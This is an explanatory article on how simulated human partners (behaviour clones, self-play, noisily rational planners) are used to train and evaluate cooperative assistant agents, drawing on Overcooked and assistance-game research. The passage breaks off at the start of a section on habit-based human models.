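# Models of human partners used to train and evaluate deep assistive agents

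## Why training an assistant requires a simulated human

An assistive agent is a program that helps a person with their task. It might carry onions for a cook, dig the foundations of a house someone else designed, or open the folder a user was about to look for. Many such agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network encodes the learned behaviour.

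A simulated robot can learn to walk using only simulated physics, but an assistant must practise helping someone over millions of moves. Researchers therefore train it with a human model instead of a person. A human model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action the human might take in a given situation.

### How much practice an agent needs

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained each agent for one billion steps of a cooking game. People played the same game at 300 steps a minute, so a billion steps would take them a little over six years of nonstop play. The study paid participants roughly $20 an hour with bonuses. At that rate, training a single agent with human partners would have cost more than a million dollars in wages. The study instead had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, which came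 to about 680,000 steps, less than a thousandth of one agent's training.

The gap has grown since. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained each agent for 3 billion steps. They ran 4,096 simulated kitchens at once, at around 30,000 steps a second, so a training run took about a day. Their 73 human participants each played six games of 200 steps, for a total of 87,600 steps, which the simulator can run in about three seconds.

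Even with smaller training budgets, assistants train for far more steps than researchers have recorded from people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded about 18,000 steps of people playing together in each kitchen, while some of their agents needed between 5 and 11 million. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained assistants for about 8.2 million steps on a house-building task in Minecraft and had 18 recorded episodes from five people.

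Recordings alone are not enough to train an assistant, because each one shows only how a person acted with a particular partner. If the agent does something that partner never did, the recording doesn't show how the person would have reacted. A model of the person always returns some action, plausible or not, and can do so thousands of times a second.

### The assistance game

The formal statement of the helper's problem is the assistance game, a two-player game with one shared reward, in which only the human knows what the reward depends on. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, worked out a version in which the hidden part is the person's goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the human a full player. The game has these ingredients:

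- a set of states S, where a state s is everything both players can see
- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and another for the assistant (the "robot"), A^R
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which gives the probability of the next state
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, each standing for one thing the human might want
- a shared reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

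A random draw sets the initial state and θ. Only the human observes θ. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward, and see each other's actions.

The human policy π_H(a^H | s, θ) gives the probability of each human action in state s when the human wants θ. The assistant's policy π_R(a^R | h) cannot depend on θ. It takes the history h instead, meaning all the states and actions so far, because any earlier action may carry evidence about the goal. The reward is missing from h too: the training algorithm uses it to improve the policy, but the assistant never gets it as an input. The quality of a pair of policies is their joint return, the expected discounted sum of shared reward:

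J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ) ]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every θ is equally likely beforehand, and the true value is 0.52. A human who maximises the value of her own output makes two paperclips. The robot can conclude only that θ is above one half, so it makes 90 paperclips, and the pair's output is worth 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she made one of each instead, and the robot took this to mean that she was nearly indifferent, it would make 50 of each and the total would be 1 + 50 = 51. Her own output would be worth 0.04 less, but the pair's total would be more than 3 higher.

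The example depends on the robot interpreting her choice correctly. The robot can infer from one paperclip and one staple that she is nearly indifferent only if nearly indifferent people tend to make one of each, which is a fact about the human policy π_H.

### What happens when the human policy is fixed

Choose one human policy and hold it still. The assistant policy that earns the highest J with it is the best response to that human. Finding it is no longer a two-player problem. Fern and colleagues showed this by folding the person's behaviour into the rules of the world, which for players who move at the same time looks like this:

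T_H(s′ | s, a^R, θ) = Σ_{a^H} π_H(a^H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R)

R_H(s, a^R; θ) = Σ_{a^H} π_H(a^H | s, θ) · R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)

Each line averages over what the human might do, leaving only the assistant's action to choose. This makes the human part of the environment. Carroll and colleagues implemented this by treating the human model's choice of action as part of the game's dynamics and then running an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm.

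What remains hidden is θ. Fern and colleagues describe the situation as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one for each goal, with the assistant dropped into one of them and not told which. The technical name is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The assistant can narrow down the goal by watching, since each human action shifts its belief b according to Bayes' rule:

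b_new(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a^H | s, θ)

Suppose a builder is equally likely to want a stone house or a wooden one. If the human model π_H picks up stone with probability 0.6 when the goal is a stone house and 0.2 when it is a wooden one, then seeing the builder pick up stone raises the assistant's belief in the stone house from 0.5 to 0.75. So π_H affects what happens next, how much that is worth, and what the assistant concludes about the goal.

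Even a single-agent problem can be very hard. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete even when the environment is deterministic. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, for which no efficient general algorithm is known. However, their proof uses a contrived human whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and they expected realistic cases to be easier. Deep reinforcement learning looks for a good approximate policy without guaranteeing that it is the best one.

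Computing the best human and assistant policies together would avoid the need for a human model, but one obstacle is the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this joint problem also reduces to a POMDP, but at each step the planner must choose what the human would do under every possible θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) count |A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R| choices per step in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With six actions for each player and ten possible goals, that is about 363 million choices, compared with six for an assistant facing a fixed human. They found a way to prune most of these choices, but planning over beliefs is still too slow to run during live help, according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which offers an exact solution for the special case where a single step settles the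 robot's uncertainty.

The other obstacle, which more computation does not seem to solve, is that the optimal pair of policies is the best two players can do only if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ.

The second obstacle is that the joint solution assumes both players have agreed on a code in advance, which nobody using a new assistant has done. Faster computers cannot remove this obstacle. Recent theory keeps a version of the assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) provides efficient learning algorithms for both the human and the assistant, which help only to the extent that real users behave like the human's algorithm.

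Fixing the human's policy also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that a human who is merely part of the environment has no incentive to teach. They proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, but a policy of the form π_H(a^H | s, θ) does not take that belief as an input. A person who notices that the assistant has missed a hint may repeat it more loudly, whereas a model of this form will do so only if the state reflects the misunderstanding.

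### Three jobs for a human model

The same kind of policy can do three different jobs, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A human model can be a training partner, a simulated person the agent practises with. It can also be a test partner, called a human proxy, which researchers keep out of training and use to score the finished agent. Strouse and colleagues used proxies as an inexpensive way to choose which agents to test with real people. Finally, a model can be a predictor that the assistant uses to guess the person's next move each time it plans ahead.

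Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two and trained one human model on each half. They used the first to train agents and the second as a proxy, to stand in for a person during testing. Without the split, a high score might mean only that the agent had learned the quirks of one model. They also built a planner that queried a human model while searching for its next move. For comparison, they trained some agents directly with the proxy, which shows roughly what an agent could score if its human model were exactly right.

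The predictor need not be a separate model. In AssistanceZero, a network learns to predict human actions from the games it plays with the training partner. The training partner has access to θ, while the predictor uses only the history. The predictions will tend to reproduce any unusual patterns in the training partner's behavior.

### The Overcooked kitchen

Much of the evidence about human models comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, built by Carroll and colleagues. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. On every step, a player can move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. Strouse and colleagues used much the same rules, but with tomatoes instead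 of onions.

There are five standard layouts:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate room. One is close to the ingredients and far from the serving counter, and the other has it the other way round.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop. The cooks can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but they block each other if they disagree.
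- Forced Coordination leaves one cook with the ingredients and dishes and the other with the pots and the serving counter, so neither can deliver a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a counter. Each cook can manage alone by walking round, but passing onions across the counter is faster.

Zhang and colleagues were still testing on these five in November 2026, though they kept them out of their own agents' training.

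In Overcooked, both cooks know the goal from the start. In assistance-game terms, Θ has a single member, so the assistant has nothing to infer about what the human wants, though it must still predict which way around the ring the other cook will go. Overcooked therefore tests coordination. A full assistance game adds a goal that the helper must infer, as in the Minecraft task, where only the human can see the plan of the house. Strouse and colleagues state that their method needs a known reward and does not teach an agent to infer preferences. A good score in Overcooked is therefore weak evidence that an agent could infer what a person wants.

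### Learning a human model and scoring it

Behavior cloning (BC) is the simplest way to get a human model from recordings. It uses supervised learning to train a network to assign a higher probability to the action the person took in each recorded situation. In Overcooked, this means sorting situations into six classes, one for each action. Training uses no reward and doesn't involve running the policy in the game.

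Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts people's actions. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each action people took, and lower is better. Suppose a person makes three moves, to which a model had given probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 1.07. This is better than guessing evenly among six actions, which would score 1.79. But if the model had given the third move a probability of 0.001, its score would have been 2.61, worse than guessing, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Carroll and colleagues had to set a minimum of 0.001 for every probability, partly because agents trained with copies of themselves were so often confidently wrong about people.

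KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q over the same actions it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is zero when the distributions p and q are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. If p is how people really behave and q is the model, the expected cross-entropy equals the randomness in people's own choices plus KL(p ‖ q). Even a perfect model of someone who turns left or right on a coin flip has a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats on those turns, so a value above zero does not by itself mean that the model is wrong. KL divergence can also be used during planning to penalize a simulated human for departing from the way recorded people play.

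## Training with optimal partners or copies of the agent

The easiest human models to build require no recordings of people. They assume that the person will play either as well as possible or the way the agent does. Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself as partners, makes the second assumption, and it has produced programs with impressive results against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues suggested that training without human opponents did these programs little harm because the games are competitive.

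### Competitive games and shared-reward games

Two small game trees illustrate the difference. In each, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person does. The first game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. If the agent goes left, a person playing well will hold it to less than 3. If it goes right, it will get at least 3, so it goes right. When the person then makes a mistake, the agent gets 7.

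In the second game, both players receive the same payoff. They each get the highest payoff, 8, if the agent goes left and the person then goes right. The agent goes left, but the person mistakenly goes left too, so both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

Larger games work the same way. Write u(π, σ) for what the agent wins when it plays policy π and the opponent plays σ. In a two-player zero-sum game, successful self-play approaches a policy π* that does as well as possible against the most damaging reply:

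v = max_π min_σ u(π, σ)

By definition u(π*, σ) is at least v for every σ, so a clumsy or eccentric opponent cannot push the agent below v. In a shared-reward game, self-play searches for the policy with the highest J(π, π), the joint return when both players use it. If the search finds the best pair of policies there is, then

J(π*, σ) ≤ J(π*, π*) for every partner σ

and nothing limits how much worse a different partner might do. The value that ideal self-play finds is a floor in a competitive game and a ceiling in a cooperative one.

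An agent with a realistic model of the person would sometimes choose not to try for the 8. Suppose that going right in the second tree gave a reward of 5 whatever the person did. If the person takes the wrong turn with probability p, going left is worth 8(1 − p) + p, or 8 − 7p, on average. That is more than 5 only when p is below 3/7, about 43%. An agent that assumes an optimal partner sets p to zero, so it goes left however often the person actually makes mistakes.

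Players who share a reward also explore less. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that self-play in a zero-sum game rewards each player for exploiting the other, which keeps creating new situations. In a cooperative game, once the players have found a strategy that works, neither gains by trying an alternative alone.

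Their example is a grid on which two players, red and blue, must step onto different green squares. Red can go up and blue down, or the reverse, and both arrangements earn the maximum score. Agents learn only one of these arrangements in each training run, so agents from different runs may head for the same square. Some conventions are much harder to guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game built around giving hints. These agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

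### What each method assumes about the partner

Carroll and colleagues tested three ways of building an agent without human data. The first was self-play using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In self-play, the agent's training partner is always its own current policy, so the agent never has to deal with a partner who moves at a different speed or prefers a different route.

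Population-based training uses a few agents instead of one. The study trained three neural networks of identical design. In each round, every pairing practised together, and a copy of the best performer then replaced the worst. The copying step also randomly raised or lowered some training settings, such as the learning rate, by a quarter. Even with several partners, the agents can settle on a common habit much as a single agent does, because they learn alongside each other for the same reward and the replacement step discards the one that works worst with the others. Strouse and colleagues later described both self-play and training within a population as prone to overfitting to the training partners. Their alternative, Fictitious Co-Play, trains a separate agent with a population of finished and partly trained self-play agents.

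Joint planning uses search instead of learning. The planner searches for the best combined plan for both cooks, carries out only its own first action, observes what the partner did, and plans again. To make this fast enough, Carroll and colleagues precomputed the best pair of walking routes for every combination of starting points and destinations. The planner then searched over larger steps, such as "get an onion" or "serve the dish", looking three deliveries ahead. They describe the resulting plans as near-optimal rather than optimal because the planner ignored some details, including the use of counters.

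Replanning lets the planner recover when the partner makes an unexpected move, but each new plan still assumes that the partner will do their half perfectly. Even if a cook has moved slowly for fifty steps, the next plan will still have them moving at full speed.

An agent that assumes its partner is optimal can coordinate badly with a person. For example, suppose that in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The layout makes it easier for the person to fetch onions and for the agent to deliver soup, so the best plan is for the person to turn round and get an onion. But the person is standing near the dishes and will probably pick one up to serve the soup. The agent expects the person to get the onion, so it keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser. Both cooks go for a dish, and the second pot stays unfinished.

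### The comparison in simulation

Carroll and colleagues compared these three with agents that used a clone, a human model made by behavior cloning. One agent learned by PPO with the clone as its partner, and a planner used the clone to predict the other cook's next move. They also tested the clone itself as the helper. Each agent then played with the held-out human proxy and was scored by the reward over 400 steps.

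Training with the clone from the beginning went badly in most kitchens. The clone could already deliver soups alone, and the agent let it do so instead of learning to play well. Training therefore started with pure self-play, and the clone gradually replaced the agent's copy as its partner. In Cramped Room, the replacement began after half a million steps and finished at 3 million. Forced Coordination didn't need this because neither cook can score alone there. In the other four kitchens, the clone-trained agent was a self-play agent that had later trained with a more humanlike partner.

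The score of the PPO agent trained directly with the proxy served as the "gold standard". Without it, one could attribute a low score to poor play by the proxy.

The self-play and population-trained agents did extremely well with copies of themselves and far worse with the proxy. As helpers, they struggled even to match the plain clone. The clone-trained agent outscored them and came closer to the gold standard. The proxy's mistakes lowered scores, since even the gold standard scored below pairs of self-play agents. But the large gap between the self-play agents and the gold standard was due to the agents, because both played with the same proxy.

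In the Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring kitchens, most of the cloned models played about as well as an average person when paired with themselves. They did significantly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so an agent that trained with them there had a much weaker partner than it would meet later.

In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the results depended on which room the agent started in. In one room, reinforcement learning worked poorly and the agent left most of the hard work to the clone. When the agent started in the other room, a team that included the proxy outscored a pair of self-play agents, probably because the proxy had the role that is hard to learn by reinforcement.

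These scores are likely to overstate how well the clone-trained agent would do with real people. The clone and the proxy are the same kind of network, trained on two halves of the same set of recordings, so the clone is almost certainly closer to the proxy than to a real person, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They also picked each clone and proxy by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher, because people usually outperform imitations of them. This accounts for the difference in skill but not for the variety in how people behave. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that agents often coordinate poorly with real people because the simulated humans in their training, cloned or otherwise, are not diverse enough.

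### A planner with the wrong human model

The planning experiments covered only two kitchens, because the search was too slow for the rest, and ran for 100 steps instead of 400, with scores multiplied by four. Two joint planners working together beat two self-play agents. When paired with the proxy, the joint planner's score fell far below the gold standard for planning. Carroll and colleagues attributed much of the drop to speed, because the planner planned for a partner that moved optimally, and the proxy, like the people it imitated, was much slower.

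The next planner predicted its partner's moves with a human model. When that model was the proxy itself, every prediction was right and performance improved markedly. When the model was the clone and the partner was still the proxy, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

The loops depended on the human models always taking their single most probable action. The experiments used this shortcut because planning around a partner who acts at random takes too much computation. Suppose the clone predicts that the other cook will step aside, but the proxy stands still. The planner waits, and the kitchen stays unchanged. Because there is no randomness on either side, the clone then makes the same wrong prediction, the planner waits again, and the cycle continues indefinitely.

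PPO trained with the same imperfect clone and still performed better, but during its training the clone sampled actions according to their probabilities. The planning result therefore shows that a slightly wrong human model can ruin performance when the agent treats the model's predictions as certain. It is weaker evidence about planning with human models in general.

### The test with people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people for the user study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The study was between-subjects, so each person played all five kitchens with only one type of agent, either self-play, population-trained or clone-trained.

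The type of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). It beat both in three of the five kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. In Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and on one side of Asymmetric Advantages, people scored higher with the clone-trained agent than pairs of people did. The clone-trained agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone modeled people poorly.

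The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt to a strange partner and the proxy can't, which would mostly help the self-play agents. The two sets of results also come from slightly different agents, because the researchers improved the training settings and reran the simulations after the user study but did not repeat the study with people.

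The result also depends on which games are included. Some participants did not try to cook and mainly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. After inspecting the games by hand, Carroll and colleagues removed 15 broken or uncooperative games with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the clone-trained agent. When the uncooperative games are put back, the effect of agent type shrinks to F(2,250) = 4.10. They report this as p < .01, although that value of F corresponds to a p of about .018. The clone-trained agent's advantage over the population-trained agent remains significant (p < .01), but its advantage over the self-play agent just misses the usual threshold (p = .06). The removals were spread fairly evenly across the agents, which makes it less likely that they created the effect, but the statistical case against plain self-play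 with real people is not strong.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues noticed that the error bars were clearly separate in only two kitchens. Another asked about the order of the kitchens, which was the same for everyone in all three groups. The fixed order doesn't favour one agent over another, but it means that differences between kitchens can't be separated from the effects of practice. The second reviewer also objected that researchers in human-robot interaction already knew not to model people as optimal. Carroll and colleagues agree that the field had embraced this point, but say that testing it in deep reinforcement learning is new.

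They also measured how well each policy predicted human moves in the games with people. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted poorly, with high cross-entropy, while the clone and the proxy predicted reasonably well. This fits their explanation that an agent trained with copies of itself is in effect working with a bad model of humans.

### How the self-play agents failed

Carroll and colleagues describe several failures that they saw both with the proxy and with people, though they present these as informal observations.

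The Asymmetric Advantages layout has two pots. The self-play agents learned to use only the top one, but people use both, so an agent would wait for the person to deliver the soup from the top pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one. The agent trained with a behavioral clone of human players used whichever pot suited the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually expected players to circulate in one particular direction during each part of the task. People have no such preference. When an agent and a person met head-on, the agent kept walking into the person until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent was more flexible. When carrying a plate to collect a soup, it took the shorter route even if someone was in the way, but when carrying onions it tended to go whichever way the person was going.

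In Cramped Room, an agent holding a soup always went right and then down to reach the serving counter, even when a person was standing in the top right corner and it could have gone down first. People worked out what it was trying to do and learned to keep clear. The clone-trained agent never learned to rely on people adjusting, because the clone it practised with did not adjust.

Training with the clone did not remove all of this rigidity. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, including the clone-trained ones. When they left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agents stopped making progress, although they were capable of every step needed to make another soup. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting an onion down and picking it up again.

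### Did the clone help only by adding variety?

Failures like these suggest a different explanation for the 2019 results. The clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it sees more of the kitchen's possible states. Perhaps that extra variety was the whole benefit, and the clone's resemblance to a person made no difference.

Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility but thought it unlikely, partly because agents from population-based training failed in the same way, even though such training should produce agents that can handle more situations. This reason is not very persuasive when the population consists of three agents that learn together and periodically copy one another.

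Their argument from planning is better. A planner works out an answer for whatever state it is in, so no state is unfamiliar to it, and the joint planner still did badly with the proxy. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, support the premise that planners can handle unusual states. They wrote small tests with an obvious right answer, such as picking up a soup left on a counter. A hand-written planner passed 86% of the tests of unusual states, whereas no agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. So a wrong assumption about the partner is enough to cause failure without any unfamiliar states. The self-play networks may have had both problems, though, so the wrong assumption wasn't necessarily the main one.

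Carroll and colleagues conceded that reinforcement learning over a wide enough set of states might recover most of the loss. Gessler and colleagues later tested this with ten PPO agents trained by self-play. Ten times during training, they let every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started further practice from the saved states. Each agent still learned only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention. The total amount of training stayed the same. The table gives the agents' average scores with a copy of themselves and with the other separately trained agents.

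| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | Ordinary self-play: with other agents | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

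With the varied starts, scores with unfamiliar partners roughly doubled in Coordination Ring and more than doubled in Counter Circuit. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners nearly closed in Forced Coordination, but only fell from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the varied starts nearly close the gap in every kitchen, and that poor coverage of states explains most of the difficulty in Overcooked.

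This experiment included no people, which matters more than the remaining gaps. Ordinary self-play agents had no trouble working with one another in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, but real people had scored more in those kitchens with a clone-trained agent than with a self-play agent. Working well with other fast, well-trained programs evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will work well with a person, who may be slow and may leave plates in odd places.

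Jha and colleagues ran an experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed in 2019. They trained a single agent by self-play across a huge number of kitchens, hoping that it would have to learn more general habits. Their program can generate about 10^17 solvable layouts. They held the five standard kitchens out of training and recruited 80 people to play, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit.

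Although the many-kitchens agent had never seen either layout, when playing with people it outscored self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained on the layout in use. It scored lower than E3T, which had also trained on that layout. E3T uses self-play with random moves mixed into the partner's behaviour, plus a network that predicts the partner's actions. But people rated the many-kitchens agent above E3T across seven questions about the experience, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it may have lost some points by readily moving out of people's way.

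Neither the many-kitchens agent nor E3T used any human data, so these results favour the variety explanation. But Zhang and colleagues found that varied surroundings are not enough to prevent private conventions. In a game where two players must stand on the same one of two goals, an agent trained by self-play with many goal positions did well with new positions, but its score dropped when it met a new partner. They then trained an agent with a population of partners, again across many layouts. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, it scored about twice as much as the self-play agent. It also scored higher with people than many-kitchens self-play did in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. This agent had also learned to predict the next state of the game, so the variety of partners may not explain all of the improvement.

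Neither of these user studies included an agent trained with a cloned model of a human. They show that an agent can work well with people without having learned from them, but they don't show whether training with a human-like partner would help more. A direct test would compare agents trained with two equally erratic partners, only one of which makes the kinds of mistakes people make.

Two studies address nearly this question, and both scored agents using simulated humans. Knott and colleagues took agents that trained with human models and started their training games from states in recorded human play. The agents then passed more of the tests for unusual situations. Their average reward with held-out human models did not improve if they had trained with clones, and fell if they had trained with hand-written models. Perhaps the clones already provided enough variety for ordinary play, or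 perhaps something else limited performance there.

In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) had limited recordings of human play and wanted agents that could work in many kitchens. Agents that trained with ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents. They then built better clones by starting from a self-play agent's network and adjusting it to fit the recordings, reasoning that people act more like optimal players than like random ones. Agents that trained with these clones did best. This suggests that the quality of the clone matters as well as variety, although a clone that can barely cook may also fail to reach many useful states.

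Variety of states also helps much less when one player knows something the other doesn't, as in a full assistance game. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see which recipe to make. In one of them, that cook can press a button to reveal the recipe to the other, but doing so loses points. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, which an unfamiliar partner can't understand. These agents averaged 154 with a copy and −55 with other agents, and varied starts raised the score with other agents only to −17. Varied starts helped more in a kitchen where the natural clue was which ingredient the informed cook put in the pot, raising scores with unfamiliar partners from 36 to 112, compared with 170 for an agent playing with its own copy.

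## Noisily rational planners as human models

Agents built for a perfect partner work poorly with people, who are slow and make mistakes. One fix is to keep the planner as the human model but let it make mistakes, with a mistake less likely the more reward it loses. This still requires only the reward and the rules of the game, not recordings of people. The standard version is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the probability of a person making a choice rises exponentially with the choice's return.

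### The Boltzmann formula

A trajectory τ is one complete sequence of states and actions. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, write its probability as

p(τ) ∝ exp( β Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) )

The sum is the trajectory's discounted return. Dividing each exponential by the total over all possible trajectories turns these weights into probabilities.

When β, the rationality coefficient, is zero, all trajectories are equally likely. As β grows, probability concentrates on the best one. Laidlaw and Dragan's example is a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Suppose the returns are 1, 2 and 1.5, and β is 2. The exponentials are then e^2, e^4 and e^3, or about 7.4, 54.6 and 20.1. This gives probabilities of about 0.09 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.24 for C. With β at 10, B would get more than 0.99. β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards,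 because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the trajectory formula in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Many distributions over routes would match the drivers' average use of motorways, side streets and left turns. The researchers chose the most random one, reasoning that any other would build in preferences that the data didn't support. This distribution has the exponential form. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance that the driver drove, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

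Ziebart and colleagues got those taxi results using a reward they had fitted to the drivers. If drivers consistently avoid left turns, the fitted reward is lower for left turns, and the habit no longer looks like a mistake. In Overcooked the reward is fixed at 20 points a soup, so the model can only explain a cook's habits as noise.

Papers also use the name "Boltzmann rational" for a slightly different model, which applies the exponential to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. The trajectory formula gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action version splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route with its own first road gets one half and the other two get one quarter each.

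### Approximating it with reinforcement learning

Nobody can list the trajectories of a real task. With six actions and 400 steps, an Overcooked game has 6^400 possible action sequences for one cook alone. Reinforcement learning gets round this by adding an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy measures how random a choice is, and for a single decision with probabilities p_i and returns r_i, the Boltzmann probabilities are the ones that maximise

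Σ_i p_i r_i + (1/β) H(p), where H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

In the commuter's case, always taking B has the highest return, 2.00, but no entropy, so it scores 2.00. Choosing evenly among the routes scores 2.05. The Boltzmann probabilities have a lower average return than always taking B, 1.79, but their entropy adds 0.42, and their total of 2.20 is the highest of any mixture.

For longer tasks, Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives a calculation that runs backwards from the last step. If the rewards already include the factor β, and s′ is the state that follows action a in state s, then

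Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

V(s) is a softened maximum of the Q-values, so worse actions also contribute to it, whereas an ordinary planner would use only the largest Q-value. The resulting policy π, called the maximum-entropy policy, produces exactly the trajectory probabilities in the formula when the environment is deterministic.

With random events, the same derivation gives a far too optimistic planner, because it averages the exponentials of the outcomes. A gamble with a 10% chance of 10 and a 90% chance of −10 has an expected value of −8, but the derivation gives it a value of 7.7. Levine instead averages the ordinary values, so the result no longer matches the formula exactly. In large tasks, a neural network approximates the policy too. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one of their Minecraft human models this way, using PPO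 with an entropy bonus.

The entropy bonus can also be read as a penalty on the KL divergence from choosing uniformly at random, since the two are equal up to a constant. This makes Boltzmann rationality a case of KL-anchored search with a random anchor policy. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same idea in terms of effort, with a person who starts out indifferent between actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good.

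### Why past mistakes don't change the prediction

The maximum-entropy policy looks only at the current state. The probability of a trajectory is therefore a product, with one factor for each action and one for each change of state. To predict the action at time t, divide the probability of everything up to and including that action by the probability of everything before it. All the earlier factors cancel:

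p(a_t | s_1, a_1, …, s_t) = π(a_t | s_t)

So once the state is known, nothing the person did earlier affects the prediction. The model treats each mistake as a fresh accident.

Suppose the commuter takes route A four days running. On the fifth morning they are at home again and the routes have the same returns, so the model still gives A a probability of 0.09. Its cross-entropy over the four days is 2.41, while guessing evenly among the three routes would score 1.10. Because A is the worst route, any β above zero gives it less than a third of the probability. The best-fitting β is therefore zero, which describes someone who picks a route at random, even though this commuter took A every day.

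Past actions do matter when the goal is hidden, because they shift the assistant's belief about θ. But the model treats each repetition as new evidence. In the earlier house-building example, one pickup of stone raised the belief in a stone house from 0.5 to 0.75, and three would raise it to 0.96. If the builder tends to keep using whatever material they used first, the second and third pickups are much weaker evidence of a stone house than the model assumes.

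### From noisy choices to habits

Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential weighting but apply it to whole policies. Their model assumes that a person sticks to one policy, which may not be the best one.

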